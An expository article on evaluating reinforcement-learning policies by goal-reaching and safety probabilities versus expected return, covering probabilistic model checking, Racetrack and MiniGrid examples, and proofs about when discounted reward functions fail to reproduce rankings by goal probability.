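# Judging trained policies by goal-reaching and safety probabilities or by expected return

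## Policies, returns and the probabilities a model checker computes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. The training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state of the environment. Policies are now usually neural networks. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

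To score a policy, practitioners usually average the total reward over many episodes. People who work in formal verification, the part of computer science that checks systems against precise requirements, instead ask how likely the policy is to reach its goal and how likely it is to end up in an unsafe state. Both ways of scoring start from the same mathematical object. Probabilistic model checkers compute the likelihoods used in the second. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the earliest algorithms to the 1980s, when the main aim was to establish that randomised programs were correct.

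### From decision process to Markov chain

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, including an initial state, a set of actions, and a table of probabilities. For each state and each action available in it, the table lists the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. The definition in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) also includes labels, such as "goal" or "crashed", that mark the states a later question will refer to.

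Suppose a car has three states: on the road, at the goal and crashed. On the road, it has three actions. *Slow* brings it to the goal with probability 0.49, crashes it with probability 0.01 and leaves it on the road with probability 0.5. *Fast* brings it to the goal with probability 0.9 and crashes it with probability 0.1. *Wait* leaves it on the road. Once the car has reached the goal or crashed, it stays in that state.

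The probability of a crash depends on both this model and the car's policy, which determines what the car does. Under the policy "always slow", no choices remain, and each step from the road leads to the goal with probability 0.49, to the crash with probability 0.01, and back to the road with probability 0.5. A system of states and transition probabilities without choices is a Markov chain, and the chain that results from applying a policy to an MDP is called the induced Markov chain. The average reward and the safety probabilities are both properties of this chain.

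A neural network can choose an action that is not available in the current state. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) handles this by adding one extra state to the model. The chain moves there whenever the network chooses an unavailable action, and it never leaves, so the mistake counts as a failure to reach the goal.

### The return

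Write R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for the rewards that an episode yields in its first, second and third step. The return is their discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it shrinks a reward once for each step of delay. The expected return of a policy π is the mean of G over all the episodes the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability:

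J(π) = E_π[G]

Suppose the car earns 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for crashing and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Under "always slow", the expected return V satisfies V = 0.49 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.99 × V. The last term covers the case in which the car is still on the road after one step, where its expected return is again V, discounted once. Solving for V gives about 96.0. The expected return is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 under "always fast" and 0 under "always wait".

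### Goal, crash and timeout

The goal probability is the probability that an episode reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state. Gros and colleagues write this condition as ¬crashed U goal, or "not crashed until reaching goal". The violation probability is the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state, written ◇crashed ("eventually crashed"). If a crash ends the episode, as it does for the toy car, the goal probability is the same as the probability of reaching the goal at all. The "until" clause matters in environments where a policy can pass through an unsafe state and continue.

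Each of these probabilities has a step-bounded form, which counts only what happens within the first n steps. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) define their safety probabilities with such a bound in *Test Where Decisions Matter* and treat the unbounded case as n = ∞. The slow car has a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance of still being on the road after n = 3 steps. The remaining 0.875 splits 98 to 2 between goal and crash, which gives a bounded goal probability of 0.8575 and a bounded violation probability of 0.0175.

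Those two numbers add up to 0.875. The missing 0.125 is the probability of a timeout, an episode that reaches neither the goal nor an unsafe state within the bound. For "always slow", the timeout probability shrinks toward 0 as the bound grows, and in the limit the goal probability is 0.98 and the violation probability is 0.02. For "always wait", the goal and violation probabilities are both 0 at every bound, and the timeout probability is 1. Subtracting the goal probability from 1 therefore does not give the violation probability when timeouts are possible, and a low violation probability is weak evidence of a good policy unless it is reported with the goal probability. Gros and colleagues call goal probability the stronger quality for the same reason, since a policy can avoid crashing by idling.

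### Computing the probabilities, or estimating them

Probabilistic model checking turns the induced chain into equations. Each state has an unknown, the probability of reaching the goal from there. The unknown is 1 at the goal, 0 at a crash, and everywhere else the weighted average of the unknowns of the possible next states. For the slow car this is x = 0.49 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.5x, so x = 0.98. Swapping the roles of goal and crash gives y = 0.01 + 0.5y, so the violation probability is 0.02. For the waiting car the equation is x = x, which any number solves, so the checker first finds the states that have no path to the goal and sets their unknowns to 0. As *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains, the problem is a system of linear equations when the model contains no choices, and PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, solve it by default with value iteration. This method starts from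 a guess and applies the equations repeatedly until the values stop changing. Starting from 0, the slow car's x takes the values 0.49, 0.735 and 0.8575 as it approaches 0.98, and the third value is the three-step goal probability from above.

The customary rule of iterating until the values stop moving can produce arbitrarily wrong results, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, though later variants of the algorithm repair this defect. The result also depends on the tolerance. Volk and colleagues computed the best achievable probability of winning Orchard, a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives, and got 0.6314 at Storm's default tolerance of one millionth but 0.5815 at a tolerance of 0.1. Computed probabilities are exact in the sense that the user chooses the numerical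 error and can make it tiny.

To use a model checker, the user has to write down a finite MDP with every transition probability, usually in a modelling language such as PRISM's own or JANI, label the goal and unsafe states, state the property, and supply a policy that gives an action for every state the chain can reach. Checking further properties of the same policy then takes little extra work. For example, Volk and colleagues took the policy that wins Orchard most often and used Storm to compute its probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrived. This probability was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy that maximises it. The checker can also leave the choices open and compute the best value that any policy could attain, which shows how much of a failure rate is due to the policy and how much to unavoidable chance in the environment. The main obstacle is usually the model's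 size. The number of states multiplies with every variable, and Gros and colleagues' finest version of a single driving map has almost 150 million states.

Statistical model checking does not list the states, so its memory use does not depend on the size of the state space. It runs the policy in a simulator for many episodes, records a 1 for each episode that reaches the goal and a 0 for each that does not, and takes the mean. If 9,790 of 10,000 episodes succeed, the estimate is 0.979. Recording a 1 for each crash instead gives an estimate of the violation probability. Each estimate comes with an error margin at a given confidence level, and running more episodes narrows the margin. Gros and colleagues call the method deep statistical model checking when the policy is a neural network. At each step, the tool passes the current state to the network and gets an action back, so it does not need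 to inspect the network's internals.

Here the user supplies an executable simulator instead of a written-out table, along with a confidence level and either the error margin or the number of episodes. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, makes this easier still with a Python tool that accepts any environment with the Gymnasium interface, the standard way to connect training software to simulators. The user adds a short function that reads a finished episode and returns 1 or 0.

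Simulation also needs a rule for when to stop an episode, which is difficult to choose for unbounded properties. A car that has driven for thousands of steps without incident may be circling forever or may be about to finish. Budde and colleagues point out that, to be certain, the tool has to detect that the run has entered a group of states that it can never leave and that contains no goal. This generally requires remembering the states visited, which loses the memory savings of simulation. Most people set a step limit instead. Gros and colleagues used 10,000 steps in the 2022 experiments. This limit changes "eventually crashed" to "crashed within 10,000 steps", which is harmless if nearly all episodes end much sooner.

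### Racetrack and MiniGrid

Much of the evidence on trained policies comes from Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game and now a standard test problem for planning and learning. The map is a grid of cells, some of them walls, with a start line and a goal line. A state consists of the car's position (x, y) and velocity (vx, vy), all integers. The car starts at rest on the start line, although some experiments place it on a random free cell.

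In each step the policy picks an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 in each of the two directions, which makes nine actions. The simulator adds the acceleration to the velocity and then the new velocity to the position. A car at (5, 5) with velocity (2, 0) that accelerates by (1, 1) gets the velocity (3, 1) and lands on (8, 6). Because the road is slippery, there is a fixed probability that the acceleration has no effect and the car moves on at its old velocity, here to (7, 5). *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) sets this probability to 0.1, and the 2022 experiments mostly use 0.2. Since velocity changes by at most one unit per step in each direction, a fast car needs several steps to brake, and a policy can make a crash unavoidable well before the car touches a wall.

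The car crashes if it leaves the map, lands on a wall or passes through one on the way. The simulator checks this by drawing a straight line from the old position to the new one and rounding points along it to the nearest cells. The car wins if one of those cells is on the goal line, even if it doesn't stop there. If a move reaches both a wall and the goal line, whichever comes first counts.

The usual rewards are 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting is the only incentive to reach the goal quickly. The goal reward is worth 82.6 in step 20 but only 67.6 in step 40. Discounting also reduces the penalty for late crashes, so a crash in step 40 lowers the return by 33.8 instead of 50.

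These numbers determine how the return weighs a crash against a finish, but the designers chose them to make training work rather than to judge how bad a crash is. The 2020 experiments included a version with a small penalty for every step, which would express the goal of finishing quickly more directly, but training then converged very poorly. The 2022 work used crash penalties between −50 and −20 because that range trained well. With harsher penalties, policies tended to stand still or drive in circles, and with milder ones they tended to crash quickly.

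MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds in which a policy steers a figure past walls, lava or moving obstacles to a goal cell. Under the standard rules, which *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out, reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), while walking into lava and running out of time both earn nothing, so the return cannot distinguish these two failures. Timeouts can be common in these tasks. In a variant with moving obstacles and a reward of −1 for a collision, the *PyDSMC* team evaluated a trained policy that reached the goal in 49% of episodes and collided in 0%. The average episode lasted 112 of the 144 steps allowed, and the team concluded that the figure often stood still until the limit.

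An evaluator choosing between several policies needs a ranking, and in the toy car example the measures give two. Expected return and goal probability both rank "slow" first, "fast" second and "wait" last, while violation probability ranks "wait" first. This conflict is easy to dismiss because nobody would choose a car that never moves. It is less clear whether the measures agree on policies that all drive, some a little faster and some a little safer. The project page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* warns that training for average reward may disregard rare but critical situations. Evaluating policies by average reward could overlook the same situations.

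## A calculation in which the two measures rank policies differently

Expected return and goal probability agree about the toy car, and under certain conditions they must agree. The usual Racetrack rewards do not meet those conditions. The calculations in this section are illustrations that mostly use the Racetrack values (100, −50 and γ = 0.99), with made-up probabilities and travel times for the example policies.

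### When the measures agree

Suppose an episode pays 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, a crash ends the episode, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The return is then 1 in every successful episode and 0 in every other, so its mean is the goal probability p:

J = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

It makes no difference whether the failures are crashes or timeouts. In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) derived the same identity for a much wider class of processes, including ones with continuous states, and used it to maximise a goal probability with the standard methods for maximising a total reward. One of their motivating examples is an investor who wants to reach a target level of wealth without first falling below a floor.

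The reward has to come only once, because the undiscounted sum grows without limit if the car stays at the goal and earns 1 in every further step. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* that the average reward per step still works in that case. Over an infinite run, a car that reaches the goal spends nearly all of its time there, so its average tends to 1. Crashes also have to be final. If a car can pass through an unsafe state and drive on, the model needs an extra yes-or-no variable that records the violation, so that a later arrival earns nothing.

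Now let the goal pay G and a crash cost C, and suppose every episode ends in one or the other. A crash then has probability 1 − p, and

J = Gp − C(1 − p) = (G + C)p − C

This expected return rises linearly with p, so the policy with the higher goal probability always has the higher expected return. With G = 100 and C = 50, a policy that succeeds in 95% of episodes scores 92.5 and one that succeeds in 85% scores 77.5. Raising the penalty to 5,000 changes the scores to −155 and −665 but not their order. Chatterjee and colleagues note that any non-negative penalty leads to the same best policy. The size of the penalty doesn't matter because every episode that avoids a crash reaches the goal.

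### A fast policy and a careful one

Discounting is enough to break the agreement, even if every episode still ends at the goal or in a crash. Consider two policies:

| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 85% of episodes, after 20 steps | 95% of episodes, after 80 steps |
| Crashes | 15% of episodes, after 10 steps | 5% of episodes, after 40 steps |

"After 20 steps" means a delay of 20 steps, which multiplies the reward by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. The expected returns are

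J(fast) = 0.85 × 100 × 0.99²⁰ − 0.15 × 50 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 69.5 − 6.8 = 62.7

J(careful) = 0.95 × 100 × 0.99⁸⁰ − 0.05 × 50 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 42.5 − 1.7 = 40.8

The fast policy crashes three times as often, but its score is about one and a half times as high. Without discounting, the fast policy would score lower, at 77.5 compared with 92.5.

A harsher crash penalty can correct the order. If the penalty is C, the two returns are about 69.5 − 0.136C and 42.5 − 0.033C, so the careful policy has the higher return only when C exceeds about 264, more than five times the usual penalty. This threshold doesn't work as a general setting because it depends on the crash probabilities. If the fast policy crashed in 20% of episodes, the threshold would be about 155, and if it crashed in 10%, about 546. Anyone who knows the probabilities well enough to choose the right penalty can use them to rank the policies directly.

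Moving the discount factor γ closer to 1 also makes the two measures agree for this pair. At C = 50, the careful policy has the higher expected return once γ exceeds about 0.9971. For any two policies with different goal probabilities whose episodes all end, some γ below 1 is high enough to make the measures agree. But slower policies need a higher γ, and with these rewards no single value below 1 works for every pair.

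### Discounting as a random clock

A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the expected return as a clock that stops the episode with probability 0.01 after each step, whatever the car is doing. Rewards before the stop count in full, and later ones are lost. The chance that the clock is still running after 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, which is also the factor by which discounting shrinks a reward 20 steps away. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) traces this interpretation to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Chatterjee and colleagues applied it to goals and showed that the expected discounted value of a goal reward of 1 is the probability of reaching the goal before a crash or the clock ends the episode.

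With γ = 0.99, the clock allows about 100 steps on average. The fast policy reaches the goal in time in 69.5% of episodes and the careful policy in 42.5%, because the clock stops more than half of the careful policy's otherwise successful trips. Episodes can now fail by timing out as well as by crashing, so the straight-line formula no longer applies.

Some tasks do end at random, such as when a machine might break down with the same small probability in every step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists random termination from outside as one of two natural meanings of a discount factor. The other is that people value earlier rewards more. The paper adds that a constant factor can be inaccurate if termination depends on the state or the action. In Racetrack, nothing stops the car at random, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that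 their discount factor improves learning but does not match the task.

Discounting can also separate policies with the same goal probability. Omidi and colleagues describe a process with three states (start, goal and unsafe) and two actions at the start. The first action stays put. The second, with one of their parameter settings, reaches the goal with probability 0.08, enters the unsafe state with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays at the start. A policy that takes the second action in every step and a policy that takes it with probability 0.01 in each step both eventually reach the goal with probability 0.8. With the Racetrack rewards, both have an expected undiscounted return of 70. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is 64.2 for the first policy and 6.4 for the second.

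Even policies with the same average travel time can score differently. A car that always arrives after 40 steps earns 66.9, while one that arrives after 10 steps half the time and after 70 steps otherwise earns 70.0 on average. Arriving 30 steps early adds more to the score than arriving 30 steps late takes away. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, therefore describe discounting as a model of an agent that is optimistic in the face of uncertainty.

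A discounted goal reward of 1 still gives a lower bound on the goal probability, since discounting can only reduce the value of a success. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, found this bound too pessimistic for long tasks and argue that adjusting γ alone cannot fix this. They divide the discounted value by the average discount factor on successful episodes. For the careful policy, this gives 0.425 ÷ 0.448 ≈ 0.95, the correct goal probability. On FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice and holes, the correction brought their estimates closer to the true probabilities. It is useful in training, where the algorithm learns discounted values. An evaluator who has a set of finished episodes can count the successes instead.

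### When driving in circles scores best

Timeouts break the agreement without any discounting. Let γ = 1 again, let a timeout pay 0, and write q for the violation probability. Then

J = Gp − Cq

A policy that drives in circles forever has p = q = 0 and scores 0. A policy whose episodes all end at the goal or in a crash scores (G + C)p − C, which is above 0 only if

p > C ÷ (G + C)

The threshold is 1/3 for C = 50 and 0.9 for C = 900. The same threshold, expressed as arrivals needed per crash, is C ÷ G. With the usual Racetrack values, a policy that crashes twice for every arrival scores the same as one that never moves. With C = 900, a policy needs nine arrivals per crash to match that score. At that penalty the fast policy scores −50 and the careful one 50, so the circling policy, which scores 0, ranks second. Once C exceeds 1,900, the careful policy also scores below 0, and the circling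 policy has the highest expected return of the three even though it never reaches the goal.

The same threshold affects training. An untrained policy rarely succeeds, so with a large penalty, standing still may have a higher expected return than any way of driving the algorithm has found so far. This would explain why the Racetrack cars stood still or circled when Gros and colleagues tried harsher penalties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same difficulty, in which an algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough to drive, and then get stuck.

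Knox and colleagues use the threshold to check reward functions. They compare a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked, and find the success probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

p = (return when parked − return after a crash) ÷ (return after success − return after a crash)

With returns of 0, −C and G, this is C ÷ (G + C). They applied the check, without discounting, to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving. Seven gave the crashed trip a higher return than the parked car, so driving had the higher expected return even at a success probability of zero. None of the nine required driving to be safer than the team's rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States for it to have a higher expected return than parking, although one was for a racing game, where that standard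 does not apply. If people accept one crash in 100,000 trips and arriving is worth 100, the crash penalty has to be about 10 million to reflect that.

With discounting and timeouts together, changing the penalty produces four different rankings of the same three policies. The scores below are for G = 100 and γ = 0.99:

| Crash penalty | Fast | Careful | Circling | Order by expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
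| 50 | 62.7 | 40.8 | 0 | fast, careful, circling |
| 300 | 28.8 | 32.5 | 0 | careful, fast, circling |
| 600 | −11.9 | 22.4 | 0 | careful, circling, fast |
| 1,500 | −134.0 | −7.7 | 0 | circling, careful, fast |

Goal probability ranks the careful policy first, the fast one second, and the circling one third. Expected return gives the same order only for penalties between about 264 and 512. At the highest penalty, expected return gives the same order as violation probability.

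### Costs per step

Designers can also encourage speed by charging a cost c for every step. If T is the length of an episode and there is no discounting, the expected return becomes

J = Gp − Cq − c × E[T]

An average episode lasts 18.5 steps under the fast policy and 78 under the careful one. With G = 100 and C = 50, their expected returns are 77.5 − 18.5c and 92.5 − 78c. The fast policy has the higher return when the per-step penalty c exceeds about 0.25, which is 0.25% of the goal reward G.

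A penalty for each step removes the incentive to circle, because a car that never stops keeps accumulating penalties, but it also creates an incentive to end the episode by any means. If the penalty is 2 per step, the careful policy scores −63.5, while a car that hits the nearest wall after two steps scores −54. Chatterjee and colleagues consider a similar reward, with a penalty of 1 per step and no extra penalty for failing, and find that it favours ending the episode quickly if the goal reward is small.

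Koenig and Liu reach a more favourable conclusion about step costs for robots that can fall into traps such as staircases, where the goal becomes unreachable. If some plan is certain to reach the goal, undiscounted step costs guarantee that the best plan does so. Being trapped has infinite cost, so even a small risk of it rules a plan out. The guarantee no longer holds if a crash ends the episode, because the costs end too.

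Koenig and Liu also show that discounting removes the guarantee. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to only 100. Suppose a safe route takes 200 steps, and a shortcut takes 20 steps but has a 10% chance of trapping the robot immediately. The expected discounted penalty is 86.6 for the safe route and 26.4 for the shortcut.

A positive reward per step has the opposite effect. Chatterjee and colleagues start from a reward of 1 at the goal, −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. When every episode ends, maximizing the expected return under this reward also maximizes the probability of reaching the goal. If reaching the goal ends the episode, adding 1 to all three values changes which policy has the highest expected return. That policy now avoids both the goal and the unsafe states for as long as possible and collects 1 in every step. In a task of fixed length, the same addition would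 raise every policy's return equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

### Episode cut-offs

A step limit ends an episode after a fixed number of steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and no discounting, the expected return under a limit of n steps is the probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so the two measures agree if they use the same limit. They can disagree if someone compares returns from short episodes with a goal probability calculated without a step limit. With a limit of 60 steps, no discounting and the usual rewards, the fast policy still scores 77.5. The careful policy never reaches the goal in time but crashes in 5% of episodes, so it scores −2.5, less than a car that circles. With a limit of 100 steps, the careful policy scores 92.5.

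The time limit can also change which behaviour is best by either measure. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a task in which a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 but causes a collision, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. The only reward is 1 at the exit. The calculation here assumes that the car otherwise stays where it is. Without a limit, always waiting is certain to succeed eventually, while always overtaking succeeds with probability (8/9)⁹, or about 0.35. With a limit of 12 steps, waiting succeeds in only 7% of episodes and overtaking in 34%. Waiting becomes the better policy when the limit is 16 steps or more. Policies that Pardo and colleagues trained with the remaining time as an input learned to adjust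 their choices to it.

With a time limit, the return can miss a failure if the penalties come after the limit. In another of their examples, a jump earns a reward of 1 but lands in a trap that gives a reward of -1 in every later step. Under a time limit, the best policy waits and jumps in the last step, for a return of 1. If the trap counts as unsafe, this policy violates safety with probability 1.

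Training software therefore distinguishes episodes that end because of the state reached from those that end because of the time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the interface of that name, calls the first kind of ending a termination and the second a truncation. After a truncation, the training algorithm can add an estimate of the rewards still to come. An evaluator who averages only the rewards received does not add this estimate, so a careful car cut off just before the goal gets the same 0 as a car that has been circling.

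## Whether a reward function can reproduce the ranking by goal probability

Since the usual Racetrack rewards can rank a reckless policy above a careful one, a designer might look for a better reward function. For training, it is enough that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest goal probability, provided the algorithm reliably finds that policy. For evaluation, the policies being compared are rarely optimal, so expected return has to rank all policies, including the bad ones, in the same order as goal probability.

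Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, adopt the stricter standard for this reason. They point out that finding the best policy for a robotics problem is typically not feasible, so the reward has to compare the imperfect policies that training might produce. They define a task as an ordering of all policies, and a reward function expresses the task only if expected return gives the same ordering. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show why such an ordering is needed with a small grid world that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it does not distinguish a policy that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

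The weaker standard is easy to meet in theory. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other makes the policy optimal, as Skalse and Abate note. But the designer has to know the best policy already. The return of any other policy depends on how often and how early it departs from the chosen one, so a policy that takes a harmless detour can score lower than one that makes a single fatal mistake.

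### A two-state proof

Suppose an agent at a start state can either wait, which leaves it there, or go, which takes it to the goal, where it stays. If its policy is to go with probability q in each step, the chance that it is still at the start after n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ. For every q above 0, this chance shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the goal probability is 1. This is true even for q = 0.0001, where the agent needs 10,000 steps on average to reach the goal. At q = 0 the agent always waits, so the goal probability is 0.

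The discounted return cannot jump like this. Let w be the reward for waiting, g the reward for going, and W the discounted value of whatever the agent earns once it is at the goal. In each step the agent either waits and faces the same situation again, or goes:

J(q) = (1 − q)(w + γJ(q)) + q(g + γW)

J(q) = [(1 − q)w + q(g + γW)] ÷ [1 − γ(1 − q)]

Because γ is below 1, the denominator is at least 1 − γ, so J is continuous in q. If J has the same value for every q above 0, it must also have that value at q = 0. So no discounted reward that depends only on the state and action can give the same return to every policy that sometimes goes and a lower return to the policy that always waits.

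Undiscounted total reward can reproduce the ranking by goal probability, because a single reward of 1 for going makes the total equal to that probability. With γ = 1, the denominator is q, which is zero at q = 0, so the continuity argument no longer applies.

Discounting breaks ties in goal probability, and it can also get strict comparisons wrong. With a reward of 1 for going, every policy that sometimes goes (q above 0) still scores higher than the one that never does. But suppose we add a third action, a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and crashes otherwise. Goal probability ranks every policy with q above 0 ahead of the gambler, and the gambler ahead of the agent that always waits. If a discounted return also ranked every policy with q above 0 ahead of the gambler, then by continuity the waiting agent would score at least as high as the gambler, and the second comparison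 would fail. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, the first comparison fails, because the policy with q = 0.0001 has a return of about 0.01 and the gambler has a return of 0.5.

Even a reward that depends on the whole history of the episode cannot reproduce the ranking if rewards are bounded. When q is tiny, the agent almost certainly behaves for a long time exactly as if it always waited, and discounting makes later rewards negligible.

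The proof uses policies that act at random, but evaluators often switch this randomness off. A similar problem arises with deterministic policies. Suppose an agent starts at one of two junctions, A or B, with equal probability, and at each junction it can exit to the goal or cross to the other junction. Of the four deterministic policies, only the one that crosses at both junctions never reaches the goal. Suppose a discounted reward gives the other three the same return. Then, for an agent starting at B, crossing and exiting at A must have the same value as exiting at B immediately, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Adding any number of crossings before the exit therefore leaves the value from each start unchanged. Because discounting makes the distant future negligible, crossing forever also has that value, so the policy that never reaches the goal gets the same return as the three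 that always do.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

The junctions are a variation on an example by Abel and colleagues. Their example is a process with two states and two actions, in which any reward that makes three of the four policies optimal makes the fourth optimal too. They studied Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier events. They considered three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For each type, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

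One such task is to choose a different action in each of two states. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the two policies that repeat the same action optimal. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If a policy goes north in some cells and east in others, each choice is acceptable on its own, and a Markov reward cannot penalise the combination. Some tasks cannot be expressed even if the designer may choose the discount factor as well as the reward.

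Such cases also arise among randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues devised a linear-programming algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a given environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

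They also trained policies in the grid world with the fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. The two policies they declared acceptable are extremely cautious. Next to the fire, these policies always choose a safe direction and rely on slips to make progress, rather than steering along the fire's edge. The learner soon found one of the two when trained with a reward computed for this task. With the ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on a policy close to those two but identical to neither.

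Abel and colleagues allow any task, so their theorem alone does not show that ranking by goal probability is one of the tasks no reward can express. Showing that requires examples like the waiting agent and the junctions. They also give a reason for caution when moving rewards between environments. A task can be expressible in each of several environments while no single reward expresses it in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions.

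### Combining several returns

Evaluators often have more than one requirement, such as few crashes and many arrivals. Skalse and Abate studied when a single reward can replace several. Suppose a rule ranks policies using only their expected discounted returns under k reward functions. They proved that a single reward can reproduce this ranking only if some weighted sum of the k rewards also reproduces it.

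This excludes lexicographic rules, which compare policies by one criterion and use the next only to break ties. Suppose an evaluator prefers the policy with the lower violation probability and uses goal probability only to break ties. One policy reaches the goal in 99% of episodes and crashes in 1%. Another reaches it in 50%, crashes in 0.99% and otherwise times out. The evaluator prefers the second policy. A score of p − wq, where p is the goal probability and q now stands for the violation probability, gives the same ranking only if the weight w exceeds 4,900. If the violation probabilities differed by one in a million, w would have to exceed 490,000. In an environment where the difference can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough for every pair of policies.

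A single reward also generally cannot express rules with thresholds. A typical rule requires a minimum level of safety and then maximises performance among the policies that meet it. This rule ranks policies below the threshold by safety alone and those above it by performance alone, whereas a weighted sum trades one for the other at the same rate everywhere. Skalse and Abate proved that the only exceptions are trivial, such as when every policy meets the threshold or when the safety and performance rewards already rank the policies identically. A single reward also cannot rank policies by the number of thresholds they meet if at least one threshold is met by some policies but not others.

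These theorems require all returns, including the single reward's, to be discounted with the same γ below 1. Goal probability is not a discounted return, as the example of the waiting agent shows, so the theorems do not apply directly to rules about goal and violation probabilities. They do apply to the probabilities of reaching the goal or crashing before a random clock stops the episode, since those are discounted returns. For the ordinary probabilities, the calculation with w still rules out weighted sums, but the proof that only a weighted sum could work is limited to the discounted case. The definition of a task as an ordering of policies still applies unchanged.

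Skalse and Abate also considered instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise entering them. But no single reward orders policies correctly in every environment, unless the instruction is vacuous, because changing the transition probabilities can change the list. A reward that penalises dead ends has the same limitation.

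### From temporal logic to reward

Much of the work on translating goals into rewards starts from linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The condition ¬crashed U goal is an LTL formula. Every LTL formula expresses an ω-regular property, which is a property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a growing trend towards stating learning objectives this way. The hope is that a program could turn any formula into a reward without knowing the transition probabilities, and that an ordinary training algorithm could then learn a policy from that reward.

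*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no single discounted reward function can reproduce the ranking in every environment, even for "eventually reach the goal". In its example, one action leads directly to the goal and the other leads to a waiting state. If the agent can never leave the waiting state, only the direct action succeeds, so a correct reward must give it a higher return by some margin. In a slightly different environment, the direct action rarely fails, and the agent moves from the waiting state to the goal with a tiny probability in each step. The waiting route is now certain to succeed eventually, but it takes so long that its discounted return hardly changes. The direct action therefore still has the higher return, although its goal probability is now lower. This is the same argument as the one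 about the waiting agent, except that the environment varies instead of the policy. It also applies to rewards that depend on the whole history.

Long-run average reward, which Omidi and colleagues also use, avoids the problem. Alur and colleagues combine it with a reward machine, which is a reward function with a small memory. The machine records when the agent has reached the goal, so the agent keeps receiving a reward of 1 per step even if it later leaves the goal. Ranking policies by average reward then gives exactly the same order as ranking them by goal probability. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Both machines can be built without knowing the transition probabilities.

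More complicated formulas are harder to capture with a reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single trip doesn't affect the average reward over an infinite run, so if the reward function has no memory, a car that makes the trip and then stays at home forever earns the same as one that never leaves. Le and colleagues proved that reward machines, which have memory, solve this problem for every ω-regular property. With a suitable reward machine, any policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best probability.

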